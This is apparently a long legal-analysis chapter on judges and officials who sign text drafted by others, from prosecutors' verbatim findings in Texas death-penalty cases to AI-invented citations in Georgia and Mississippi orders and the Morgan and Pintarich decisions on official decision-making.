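The time between filing and signing is an unreliable measure of reading time, however, because a judge may have received the text earlier. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed six days before the prosecutors filed their draft. Steiker and colleagues also found sticky notes in the files, including one in which a prosecutor asked the clerk not to send a document up because "I will give judge a copy". Such a delivery may have given the judge more time to read, but it could also be an ex parte contact. A short interval therefore suggests either a hurried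 signature or a private handover, and the file may not show which.

Signatures by the wrong judge are more revealing. In February 2013 Judge Denise Bradley, who was not assigned to the case, signed the state's findings against a prisoner named Thompson one day after the state filed them and ten days before Thompson filed his own. The assigned judge signed an identical copy two weeks later, and Bradley then withdrew hers as "signed in error". In another case an incoming judge signed 243 proposals on the third day of his term, and his predecessor, who had already left office, signed the same text two weeks later.

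Bradley had no reason to know anything about Thompson's case, yet she and the assigned judge produced the same document. This shows that a reader can't tell from the text or the signature whether a judge considered the case or could not have considered it. It doesn't prove that the assigned judge failed to do so.

### How unlikely is it that careful judges made so few changes?

Whether eight altered sets out of 191 is suspiciously few depends on how often a careful judge would find something to change. Suppose the answer is one set in ten. Careful judges would then alter about 19 of the 191 on average. If the sets are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* alterations is

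C(191, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(191 − *k*)

where C(191, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sets from 191. Adding the results for every *k* from zero to eight gives about 0.0025, or one chance in 400. It would be surprising for a court full of careful judges to make so few changes.

The result depends heavily on the guess that a careful judge would alter one set in ten. If the rate were one in twenty, the chance of eight or fewer would rise to 38 per cent, and the count would be unremarkable. The length of the drafts gives some reason to think the higher rate is fair to the judges. With 111 proposals in an average set, and errors scattered at random, a judge would have reason to alter about one set in ten even if only one proposal in a thousand were wrong. If one in a hundred were wrong, it would be two sets in three. Real errors probably cluster in particular drafts, so fewer sets would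 need altering.

The 191 sets are probably not independent, because a single prosecutors' office wrote the drafts and many of the judges signed several sets. A good drafter or a careless judge would therefore affect many cases. This means the sets contain less information than 191 unrelated decisions would, and the true odds are less extreme than one in 400. The pattern was not limited to a few judges, though, since 34 of the 40 with complete records never departed from a draft.

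The calculation also assumes drafts of ordinary quality in ordinary disputes. Harris County's drafts may have been better. The prosecutors had years of practice, and some of the documents are titled "Amended Proposed Findings", so somebody had revised them before the judge signed. If a judge had asked for the revision, comparing the signed text with the final draft would not reveal that change. Prisoners' claims may also have been weak as a group, although that would explain the denials better than the word-for-word copying.

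The evidence about an individual judge is much weaker. Judge Belinda Hill signed 15 sets without changing any. A careful judge who changes one set in ten would sign 15 in a row unchanged about 21 per cent of the time, and a single set unchanged 90 per cent of the time. A judge who never reads drafts is only about 1.1 times as likely as this careful judge to leave a single draft unchanged, so one unchanged draft should barely affect a reviewer's opinion.

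A high adoption rate can also mean that judges read good drafts and agreed with them. Steiker and colleagues point out that Harris County trial judges, unlike judges of the Court of Criminal Appeals, have no law clerks. A judge without clerks might check a draft carefully and see no point in rewriting it. But at least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had worked for the district attorney, and all had to win partisan elections, which may have made them too ready to trust prosecutors. The adoption rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A reviewer also needs to know how many mistakes the drafts contained. Seeded-error tests are designed to provide this information by planting known mistakes in drafts.

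### An adopted finding that the trial record contradicts

Some of the Harris County drafts contained serious mistakes that nobody had planted. Anthony Medina argued that his trial lawyers should have obtained records of his good behaviour in jail. His lead lawyer replied in an affidavit that leaving them out was a strategic choice, because "juries are typically not impressed" by such evidence. The trial transcript contradicts this. In closing argument, the defence told the jury that Medina had caused no problems in jail, until the prosecution objected that no evidence supported this. Judge Marc Carter nonetheless adopted all 254 of the state's proposals, which repeatedly relied on the affidavit, calling it "credible".

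The affidavit and the findings also both misspell the name of the second defence lawyer, Millin, as "Mullin". Steiker and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor wrote the affidavit as well as the findings, which were the judge's assessment of that evidence. She could instead have copied the mistake from the affidavit, but the lead lawyer had tried earlier cases with Millin and would probably have known how to spell his name.

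Martin Draughon's case also went wrong, and a federal court corrected it. Draughon had killed someone while fleeing a robbery and testified that he had aimed above the crowd. The state's expert told the jury that the bullet showed no sign of a ricochet. In the habeas proceeding, Draughon produced another expert who had found such signs. The trial judge held no hearing and signed the prosecutors' findings, which dismissed the new evidence as not credible. A federal judge held a hearing, found the ballistics evidence important, and granted relief on both guilt and sentence. The Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in 2005.

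These cases show that at least some drafts needed corrections they did not get. They don't show how common that was, since critics of the practice selected them, and Marcus, one of the three researchers, was representing Medina in federal court at the time.

### What federal courts do with copied state findings

Draughon's success was unusual because federal law strongly protects state findings. A prosecutor's draft typically passes through two state courts before the case reaches federal court. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gives a trial judge "almost total deference" on what happened, and often adopts the judge's findings in a two-page order. A 2002 study found that the court adopted them without revision in 92 per cent of the cases examined.

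The court has examined recommendations more closely when they favoured the prisoner. When it rejected the recommendation in Cathey's favour, it noted that the judge had signed it on her last day in office. It had accepted several recommendations against prisoners from judges who were also about to leave office.

The prisoner can then go to federal court, where the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 applies. If a state court has "adjudicated" a claim "on the merits", a federal court can grant relief only if the state decision conflicted with clearly established Supreme Court law, applied that law unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts given the evidence before the state court. Federal judges also presume that each state finding of fact is correct unless the prisoner rebuts it with clear and convincing evidence. This presumption is harder to overcome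 than the clearly erroneous standard in an ordinary appeal.

Steiker and colleagues argued that a judge who merely signs the prosecution's text may not have adjudicated anything, in which case the statute's protection should not apply. They proposed that federal courts look for signs such as a very quick signature, obvious misspellings, private contact with prosecutors and a judge's habit of copying. Comparing documents can reveal most of these signs.

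The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument three months after their article appeared. Ray Freeney, sentenced to death for murdering two women, said his trial lawyers had not properly investigated his abusive childhood. After the state appeal court asked for further findings, Judge Renee Magee gave both sides 21 days from the arrival of the trial lawyers' affidavits to submit drafts. Six days after the state filed its draft, and before Freeney had filed anything, Magee adopted the state's version.

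In *Ray McArthur Freeney v. Lorie Davis* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that no reasonable jurist could debate whether to defer. It explained that "adjudication on the merits" means only that the state court ruled on the substance of a claim instead of rejecting it on procedural grounds, and that the phrase "does not speak to the quality of the process". The court relied on an earlier decision in which it had deferred to an order that a state judge requested ex parte and signed verbatim, without giving the prisoner a chance to object.

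Freeney's case was a difficult test for the critics because he had submitted his own findings in the first round and new affidavits in the second, so the court could say that he had been heard. The federal trial judge had also concluded that he would lose even without any deference. But the Fifth Circuit's reasoning doesn't depend on those facts, and under it, comparing the draft with the signed text is of little use. A prisoner in Texas has a better chance challenging the state court's result, as Draughon did when he persuaded the federal courts that the state court had applied federal law unreasonably. Some other federal appeals courts are more receptive to complaints about process and have treated a defective method of finding facts as one form of unreasonable determination.

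The Supreme Court refused to hear Freeney's appeal on 20 May 2019, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping*. The refusal set no precedent but left the Fifth Circuit's rule in force. The same page describes a case from Bexar County, which includes San Antonio. Juan Castillo won a stay of execution on 28 November 2017 so a judge could examine his claim that prosecutors had used false testimony from a prison informant. Prosecutors submitted proposed findings two days later. The judge adopted them the next day, before Castillo's lawyers could respond, and changed only the signature line. The Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the ruling, and Texas executed Castillo in May 2018.

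The Eleventh Circuit refused to defer to the copied findings in Jefferson five months after the Supreme Court declined to hear Freeney's case. It applied the older statute, which let it ask whether the state judge had given Jefferson a full and fair hearing. The Fifth Circuit had held that the 1996 Act does not require such a hearing before a federal court defers to state findings.

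## What appeal courts order when a signed decision was not checked

Ray Freeney gained nothing by complaining about the copied findings in his case. When appeal courts do object to how a judge produced a decision, they can respond in several ways, from reprimanding the judge to sending the case to a new one, and their choice determines who bears the consequences of the judge's lapse.

| Remedy, from mildest to strongest | What the losing side gets | Who bears the cost |
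|---|---|---|
| Criticize the judge but affirm | An acknowledgement | Mostly the loser, who paid for the appeal |
| Read the record more closely | Protection against findings without evidence | The appeal judges |
| Send the case back for the judge's own findings | A second look by the same judge | The parties, who wait; the winner loses the judgment for now |
| Order a new hearing or trial | Another chance to persuade the judge | Both sides, who pay their lawyers again |
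| Bar lawyers from drafting the new decision | Reasons the opponent did not write | The judge and any staff |
| Assign a new judge | Someone with no earlier ruling to defend | The new judge, who must learn the case |

This ordering is approximate, and courts often combine remedies. For instance, a ban on lawyers' drafts only makes sense together with an order to decide again.

Criticism has had little effect, since a judge whose ruling survives has little reason to stop copying. All but one of the federal appeal courts had denounced copied findings by 1964, yet Judge Schwab copied an entire opinion in Bright almost forty years later.

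An appeal court can avoid a second hearing by working through the evidence itself, as Singapore's did in Lim Chee Huat. A case that depends on the credibility of witnesses usually has to be sent back for another hearing.

In Ramey Construction v. Apache Tribe (1980), a building dispute, the trial judge adopted one side's proposed findings verbatim. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, sent the case back because it wanted the judge's own findings. Since Bessemer, federal appeal courts have found it harder to justify sending a case back for copying alone. The Third Circuit did send Bright back, but partly because of how the judge had obtained the draft.

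Another weakness of a plain remand is that the judge already has a result in mind and may ask the same lawyer to write it up again, as happened in Steven Butler's case in Texas. An appeal court that objects to who wrote the original decision therefore has some reason to specify who may write the new one.

A new trial burdens the parties much more. In Perlow, it meant repeating fifteen days of evidence about custody while the child grew older. In Cojocaru, the new trial that the provincial appeal judges ordered would have taken a large award away from a brain-damaged boy because of how the trial judge had written his reasons. Courts are understandably reluctant to order one against a winner who may deserve to win, although a winner whose lawyer wrote the text has less reason to complain.

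Courts can also fine or suspend a lawyer who submitted a bad draft. This may deter others, but it does not change the decision, so courts combine it with one of the other remedies.

### Shahid: two invented cases in a divorce order

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, had moved to Texas after they separated, and he notified her by publication, a public notice that the law allows when a diligent search for the other spouse has failed. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying that Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

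In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia said the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Lynch had cited seven cases in her response to Shahid's petition. None of them seems to exist, and two reappeared in the order. When Shahid pointed this out on appeal, Lynch did not address it and filed a brief with 15 citations. The court counted seven citations to invented cases and four to real cases unrelated to the argument. Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal.

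Esaam argued that Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law, which often ends the appeal. But the appeal court held that Shahid had rebutted this "presumption of regularity" by showing that the cited cases did not exist. It vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. The appeal court could not have decided the dispute itself because it had no record of the first hearing.

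In Cojocaru, a party proved massive copying but could not rebut the Canadian presumption that the judge had considered the case. Shahid rebutted a different presumption, that the court had followed the law, by pointing to two citations to cases that could not be found. Her task was much easier because she didn't have to prove anything about the judge's thinking, and anyone with access to a legal database can search for a cited case.

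The court also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allowed, for the appeal brief. The judges made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order, because a Georgia appeal court can't take evidence on disputed facts. So nobody was penalized for the order, and the judges didn't explain how the trial judge came to sign it.

The court only speculated that AI had written the brief. It noted that 73 per cent of the citations were bogus and compared this with a Stanford study, in which general-purpose models gave false answers at least 75 per cent of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The invented cases are much stronger evidence of AI use than the percentage, which is weak evidence because the two figures measure different things and the study tested models, such as ChatGPT 3.5, that were already old by 2025.

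Lawyers had probably filed hundreds of invented citations in American courts by then. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* described *Shahid* as the first case in which its author had seen a court point out that a judge had included one.

### Payne: a shorter draft with the same false citations

Ten months later, Georgia's highest court dealt with the same problem in a murder case. In May 2019 Hannah Payne followed Kenneth Herring after he left the scene of a minor traffic accident, then confronted and shot him. She said the gun went off in a struggle. After a jury convicted her, she asked for a new trial, arguing that her lawyer should have raised two more defences, including citizen's arrest. Judge Jewel Scott denied the request in September 2025, in an order that an assistant district attorney, Deborah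 Leslie, had largely prepared.

At oral argument in March 2026, Chief Justice Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the point. Leslie replied, "I did prepare an order, that order was revised." Peterson pointed out that her brief to the trial court also cited the nonexistent cases.

The order had changed, but Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared Leslie's 37-page draft with the 33-page order that Scott signed and found the same number of citations in both.

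Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, reports that nine days after the argument, Leslie admitted she had used AI to write the proposed order and the state's briefs against a new trial, and had not verified the citations. The court had asked her about nine false or misused citations in the order, and she found twelve more in her trial briefs. Although she was checking her own work for the state's highest court, with her career at risk, she still missed at least one, which the justices found and which was also in the signed order.

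If Leslie had never admitted using AI and the cited cases had been real, the four missing pages would have counted in the order's favour. Under Bessemer and Cojocaru, a reviewer who compares the two texts treats departures from the draft as signs of independent work. Cutting about a tenth of a document looks like a real departure, unless some of the difference is layout. The cut probably means that somebody read at least part of the draft, but a person can delete repetition, tighten sentences and rearrange paragraphs without opening any of the cited cases.

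A person can edit a draft for clarity and relevance without checking it. To check a citation, a reader has to find the case and see whether it supports the sentence. The pen marks in Escobedo's findings were better evidence of checking than the cuts in Payne's because whoever struck out the date and place apparently knew or had looked up something outside the text. A reviewer who compares a draft with a signed decision should therefore give most weight to changes that the signer could only have made by consulting the record or the law.

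The other usual safeguard, the losing side's chance to object, also failed. Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, apologized to the court for not catching the errors and said he sometimes doesn't read every case cited in his opponent's brief. Lawyers mostly look for weak arguments and may not suspect that a case doesn't exist.

In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one without false citations. Neither side's lawyers may prepare the new order. The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required 12 extra hours of legal education, and admonished both Leslie and the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented only from the admonishment of the office, noting that the district attorney had apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

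The ban on lawyers' drafts is stricter than the remedy in *Shahid*, but the remand is narrower. Land did not order a new hearing or tell the trial judge to reconsider whether Payne's lawyer had failed her. A judge could comply by keeping the result and the argument and replacing the bad citations with good ones. Although the ban doesn't stop chambers from using AI, it does require someone there to replace the citations, and that person may find that no real case supports a particular point.

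The court had already ordered the state's lawyers to produce all their communications with the trial court about the proposed order, and it confirmed that this included any letter of apology. This less conspicuous part of the ruling may be more useful for finding out what happened, because the messages might show who removed the four pages and whether the judge had given instructions. Courts in most of the older cases had to guess at such things from the text and the dates.

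As of October 2026, it was unclear whether the trial court had issued the new order. The May decision left Payne, who was sentenced to life plus 13 years, without a valid ruling on her request for a new trial. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reported that the case had prompted another Atlanta-area court to require disclosure of AI use in filings.

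### Losing the right to complain

In June 2026, five weeks after *Payne*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia criticized another order that a lawyer had drafted. Berman quotes the opinion, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. The order applied federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one that did not exist. The court found it "troubling" that the plaintiffs' lawyer had submitted the order and "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of these errors. It reminded lawyers and judges "yet again" of their duties.

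Only one of those faults involves an invented case. A judge who knew the subject could have noticed some of the others by reading the order, since confusing two kinds of claim is an error in its reasoning. Such errors are better evidence about whether the judge thought about the case than a false citation, which a thoughtful judge could miss by trusting the lawyer. But judges also make these errors on their own.

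A party who doesn't object in time to a court's reliance on fictional cases can forfeit the objection, which usually means they can't raise it on appeal. Berman reported in March 2026 on a litigant who forfeited such a claim. The rule encourages parties to object while the trial judge can still easily fix the problem, and stops them from saving an objection in case they lose.

The justices were more generous to Payne and acted on the false citations even though her lawyer had not raised them. Under a strict forfeiture rule, the invented cases would have stayed in the order that left her convictions in place. But the justices also had their own reasons to intervene. The state had put false citations in its brief to them too, and they complained that dealing with the misconduct had distracted them from the merits of the appeal.

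A court could reasonably treat a party more strictly if the invented cases were in the opponent's brief, which the party had time to check, than if they first appeared in the signed decision. Both Shahid and Payne had that opportunity before the judge ruled, and neither court held it against them. Strictness is hardest to justify when the litigant has no lawyer and no access to a legal database. Forfeiture also determines only what the litigant can demand. The court still has an interest in correcting a ruling that cites nonexistent law, regardless of who should have noticed.

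### Mistakes made in the judge's own chambers

In two federal cases from the summer of 2025, the false material came from the judge's own staff. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case that cited nonexistent case law and statements nobody had made. Rumberger | Kirk's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Proceedings Underscore Need for Strong Protocols* reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. The lawyers in the case pointed out the errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion and later replaced it. When Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley asked for an explanation, Neals blamed the intern's use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

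No appeal court had to order this withdrawal. Withdrawing a bad decision promptly is the cheapest effective remedy because it spares the parties an appeal, but it depends on the judge's candour and on a thorough second check. Judge Henry Wingate's attempt to correct an order in Mississippi lacked both candour and a thorough check.

Teachers, students, parents and others had sued to block a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, against the law. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists what was wrong with it:

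- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
- It said that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes, without any evidence.
- It quoted four phrases from the law that are not in it.
- It cited declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

The state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate's court took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. It refused to restore the first version and called the errors "clerical".

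In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to combine public information from the docket. He said someone had then filed this early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks. He said he had removed it so that nobody would cite it in later cases, and that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core reasoning. He also said that the docket openly recorded the replacement. Even if it did, readers can't learn what was wrong with an order from a note that it has been replaced.

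The explanation is plausible for the first order, since an early draft can easily contain material that a later check would remove. It doesn't account for the corrected order, which still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit decision, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk. The news outlet Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. In his letter three months later, Wingate described the errors and his new safeguards but didn't mention the citation.

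The court knew its order contained inventions, went through it again, and still left one in. Perhaps the staff did the natural thing and corrected only the mistakes they already knew about. But finding four imaginary witnesses should have made them doubt every other statement from the same source. The safe course is to start again from the record, or at least to check the whole text as if it were new.

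### Why the Fifth Circuit chose a new judge

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law until the court decides the whole case, and the state appealed. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit told the lawyers to be ready to argue about whether another judge should take over the case. Judge Jerry Smith of the appeals court asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the AI errors were serious. McDuff agreed they were, but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

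McDuff distinguished the decision from the text that explains it. A judge may weigh the arguments carefully, reach a conclusion and then sign a clerk's terrible account of it. Judge Jacobson in Iowa said something similar about his ghostwritten divorce rulings. A false quotation shows that nobody checked it, but McDuff was right that it doesn't show who decided the case. However, the written reasons are normally the parties' only evidence of how the judge decided, and these included material that nobody had put before the court.

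*5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, a Law360 article, reports that an appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations in an order had not swayed the decision. The approach implied by this question would reverse the usual burden. Cojocaru required the losing side to show that the judge had not decided independently. Here, the party defending the order would have to show that the invented material made no difference, which is almost as hard to prove.

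On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to assign the case to someone else "for all further proceedings". Smith wrote that the proceedings had been "a botch job, to say the least". Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, notes that the court considers reassignment an extraordinary power and rarely uses it. The panel found that the case met both of the circuit's tests for reassignment.

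The invented parties and witnesses were in the restraining order, but the appeal was against the later injunction. The panel had other grounds too, since Smith thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. If misreadings were the only problem, an appeal court would usually correct the law and return the case to the same judge. The fabrications and the way Wingate's court handled them better explain why the case went to a new judge. Smith was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached the original order to a later motion, because the court had removed it from public view.

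Smith went further than the evidence when he wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". Invented witnesses are evidence of carelessness but little evidence of motive, and a judge with an agenda would have more reason than most to get the names right. The third judge on the panel, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the remedy, so only two judges signed the criticism although all three agreed on a new judge.

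In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the remedy fell hardest on the plaintiffs, who had not caused the problem. With the injunction gone, Mississippi can enforce the law against teachers and professors while the case continues. In *Shahid* the losing party's opponent had apparently supplied the false text, and in *Payne* the state had, but the *Fitch* plaintiffs lost their injunction partly because of what happened in the judge's chambers. They might have lost it anyway, given the appeal court's view of the law. The panel spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the statute.

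The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. The Fifth Circuit had ordered a $2,500 sanction in another case about AI-fabricated citations, and Leslie was barred from practicing before Georgia's highest court for six months. The difference is partly justified, because judges answer to a separate disciplinary process and an appeal court's main task is to correct the decision. But it means that the main penalty for a judge who signs unchecked text is damage to their reputation.

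The result also contrasts with Freeney's case, in which the same court would not consider how quickly a Texas judge had copied the state's findings. Different law explains much of the contrast. A federal appeal court supervises federal trial judges directly and can take a case away from one of them, but Congress has left it much less power over state judges' rulings against prisoners. Even so, the court looked more closely at how a judge had produced an order in a case about a Mississippi statute than in one about a death sentence.

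### Do invented citations get stronger remedies because they are easy to prove?

Ease of proof seems to matter a great deal. *Shahid*, *Payne*, *Fitch* and *Ingram* all involved statements that a reader could prove false without knowing anything about the judge's thinking, and in each case the appeal court cancelled a ruling. In *Ingram*, for example, the order said that the judge had presided at a trial he had not attended. Harris County prisoners could often show that a judge had signed a hundred or more findings without altering a word, but this usually did not help them.

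An invented citation often does less harm to the losing party than an unexamined finding. An appeal court can replace a false authority with a real one, or discover that there is none, but it can't repair a credibility finding that the trial judge never considered. Appeal courts may still respond more strongly to invented law because it can mislead later courts and embarrasses the whole system in a way that a copied paragraph does not, and they may want to make an example of it. If they matched the remedy to the harm that an appeal can't repair, they would respond more strongly to unexamined findings of fact.

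How people responded once the errors were found probably matters too. Lynch filed more false citations when Shahid challenged the first ones. Leslie initially suggested that someone else's revisions were responsible. Wingate's court hid the original order and left an invented case in its replacement. Neals withdrew his opinion, and no appeal court intervened. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the reaction to them. The sample is also skewed, because no court writes an opinion about an invented case that nobody noticed.

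An invented case in a signed decision is strong evidence that the signer was careless, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the signer was careful. Suppose that one draft in ten contains an invented case, and that a careful signer, who looks up every citation, catches it 95 per cent of the time, while a careless signer never does. Invented cases then survive in 10 per cent of the careless signer's decisions and 0.5 per cent of the careful signer's, so they appear 20 times as often in the careless signer's work. But 90 per cent of the careless signer's decisions contain no invented case, compared with 99.5 per cent of the careful signer's. If drafting tools stopped inventing cases, both of these figures would be 100 per cent, and a reviewer could not use this test to tell the two signers apart.

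A lawyer or a clerk can also run a citation checker over a draft before the judge sees it. This is well worth doing because it protects the public from false law. But it also removes the most easily proved sign of an unread draft, and it doesn't make the judge any more likely to read the draft. If someone had deleted the nonexistent case from the order in Henry County Schools, the order would still have confused two kinds of claim.

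Appeal courts need other evidence to detect unexamined reasoning, and they have the power to ask for it. The Georgia Supreme Court demanded the messages between the prosecutors and the trial court, and the Third Circuit obtained the defence lawyers' draft in Bright. Both requests take far less work than a new trial, and an appeal court can make them before it chooses a remedy.

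## When an agency official signs what others or a machine prepared

Government agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and the official who signs a decision has often written none of it. Legislatures give powers to a single office-holder, such as a minister or tax commissioner, who could not use them without staff to collect evidence and draft decisions. Having help is not in itself grounds for objection, so courts have had to work out how much of the job the official must do in person. American and Australian judges have asked whether the official thought about the case, while under European data-protection law the main question is whether the official was in a position to change the result.

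### The Morgan cases

In June 1933 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Agriculture, lowered the fees that commission agents could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law let him set fees only after a "full hearing". The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from private talks with his staff. The trial court struck out these allegations before the agents had a chance to prove them.

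The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Wallace's order recited "careful consideration of the entire record in this proceeding", but Chief Justice Hughes wrote that such recitals cannot be conclusive, because otherwise officials could satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". Recitals can be false, as in the later case of *Ingram*, where the Alabama judge signed a statement that he had watched a trial he never attended.

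Hughes summed up the duty as "The one who decides must hear." He allowed assistants to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, but the official who decides must still consider and appraise it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a rate order is invalid if an assistant considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary did not. It left open whether the Secretary could delegate the whole task, but if he could, the assistant would have to make the order too.

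Wallace had to rely on help in this case. The record had about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. At two minutes a page, reading it would have taken him about 370 hours, or nine full working weeks. He signed the order less than twelve weeks after the final argument, while also running a department.

The agents then got to question Wallace, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) describes his answers. He had dipped into the record from time to time "to get its drift". He took home the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument and read them. The department's Bureau of Animal Industry had written 180 findings, which he discussed with its officials and accepted, apart from changes to some rates. He called the order "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the bureau's men.

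The two sides disagreed about what those changed rates showed, much as later reviewers have disagreed about edits. The government argued that Wallace had shown independent judgment by changing three of the most important items in the schedule. The agents replied that he would have been no better off if he had filled in a wholly blank schedule. A person can choose a number without examining the evidence for it, so their reply is also a fair objection to the Florida decision in *Cabrera*, where the judge filled in the alimony amounts in the wife's draft.

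Hughes cancelled the order in 1938 even though he assumed that Wallace understood the evidence well enough. He objected that the bureau that wrote the findings had also prosecuted the case, and that the agents first saw the findings when they received the final order. The government had filed no brief, and its lawyer had kept his oral argument "very general". Hughes compared this to a judge who lets the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings, discusses them privately with that lawyer and adopts them without showing them to the other side. He wrote that a court would have "no hesitation" in cancelling that judge's decree.

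The government complained that there was "no logic" in calling an adoption independent only if the opponent had a chance to criticize the draft. It had a point, since objections don't prove that the official thought about them. But an official facing 11,000 pages needs the guidance that objections give more than most officials do.

Five weeks later, the Court refused to rehear the case and gave a somewhat different reason, writing that Wallace had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". The 1938 decision therefore supports one rule about what the parties were allowed to see and another, much harder to enforce, about what the official considered.

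### Why nobody may question the Secretary

While the lawsuits continued, the trial court held more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. Wallace reopened the case to decide what reasonable rates would have been. The agents sued again, and the trial court let them question Wallace about how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the trial court should not have let the parties question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. Justice Frankfurter wrote that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence, and he compared the Secretary to a judge, whom parties may not question in this way either.

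The 1936 and 1941 rules are in tension. The official must consider the evidence but does not have to answer questions about whether they did, even though they know best. Much of what the Court knew in 1938 about Wallace's methods came from the kind of testimony it ruled out three years later. In 1971 the Court recognized an exception for challengers who make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, but those challengers need the testimony least.

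The 1941 rule has sensible reasons behind it. Without it, any company that disliked a regulation could put a cabinet member on the witness stand. The testimony would often be poor evidence too, because most officials would be less frank than Wallace was, and few would admit to signing something unread.

As a result, reviewers have to rely on outward signs: who wrote the draft, whether the same people argued the case, whether the affected party saw the draft, what the official changed, and how quickly they signed. Appeal courts use the same signs when a judge has copied from a lawyer, and they start from a similar assumption of good faith, which in Canada is called the presumption of judicial integrity. Drafting software can also provide logs of when somebody opened a file.

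### Pintarich: a letter that nobody had read

An Australian agency has defended itself on the ground that its official had not reached a conclusion. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. A tax officer named Celantano discussed the debt with both men. He typed some details into a computer template, and the system sent a letter in the name of the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included estimated interest, by the end of January.

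Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not decide again.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the tax office's letter was that the payment would settle Pintarich's whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano, the tax official, had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached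 no conclusion about waiving the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether an authorized official, doing his normal work, had produced something that the world at large would understand as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a typing error and signs without checking, and reasoned that nobody would let the official disown it. He also found it artificial that the tax office stood by the letter's payment arrangement while disowning the part about interest. Kerr thought the law had to accept that decisions can happen "independently of human mental input", and pointed out that some Australian statutes already let computer programs make them.

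Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity and doubted the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare. A 2017 news report had found 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that authorized computers to make decisions for officials.

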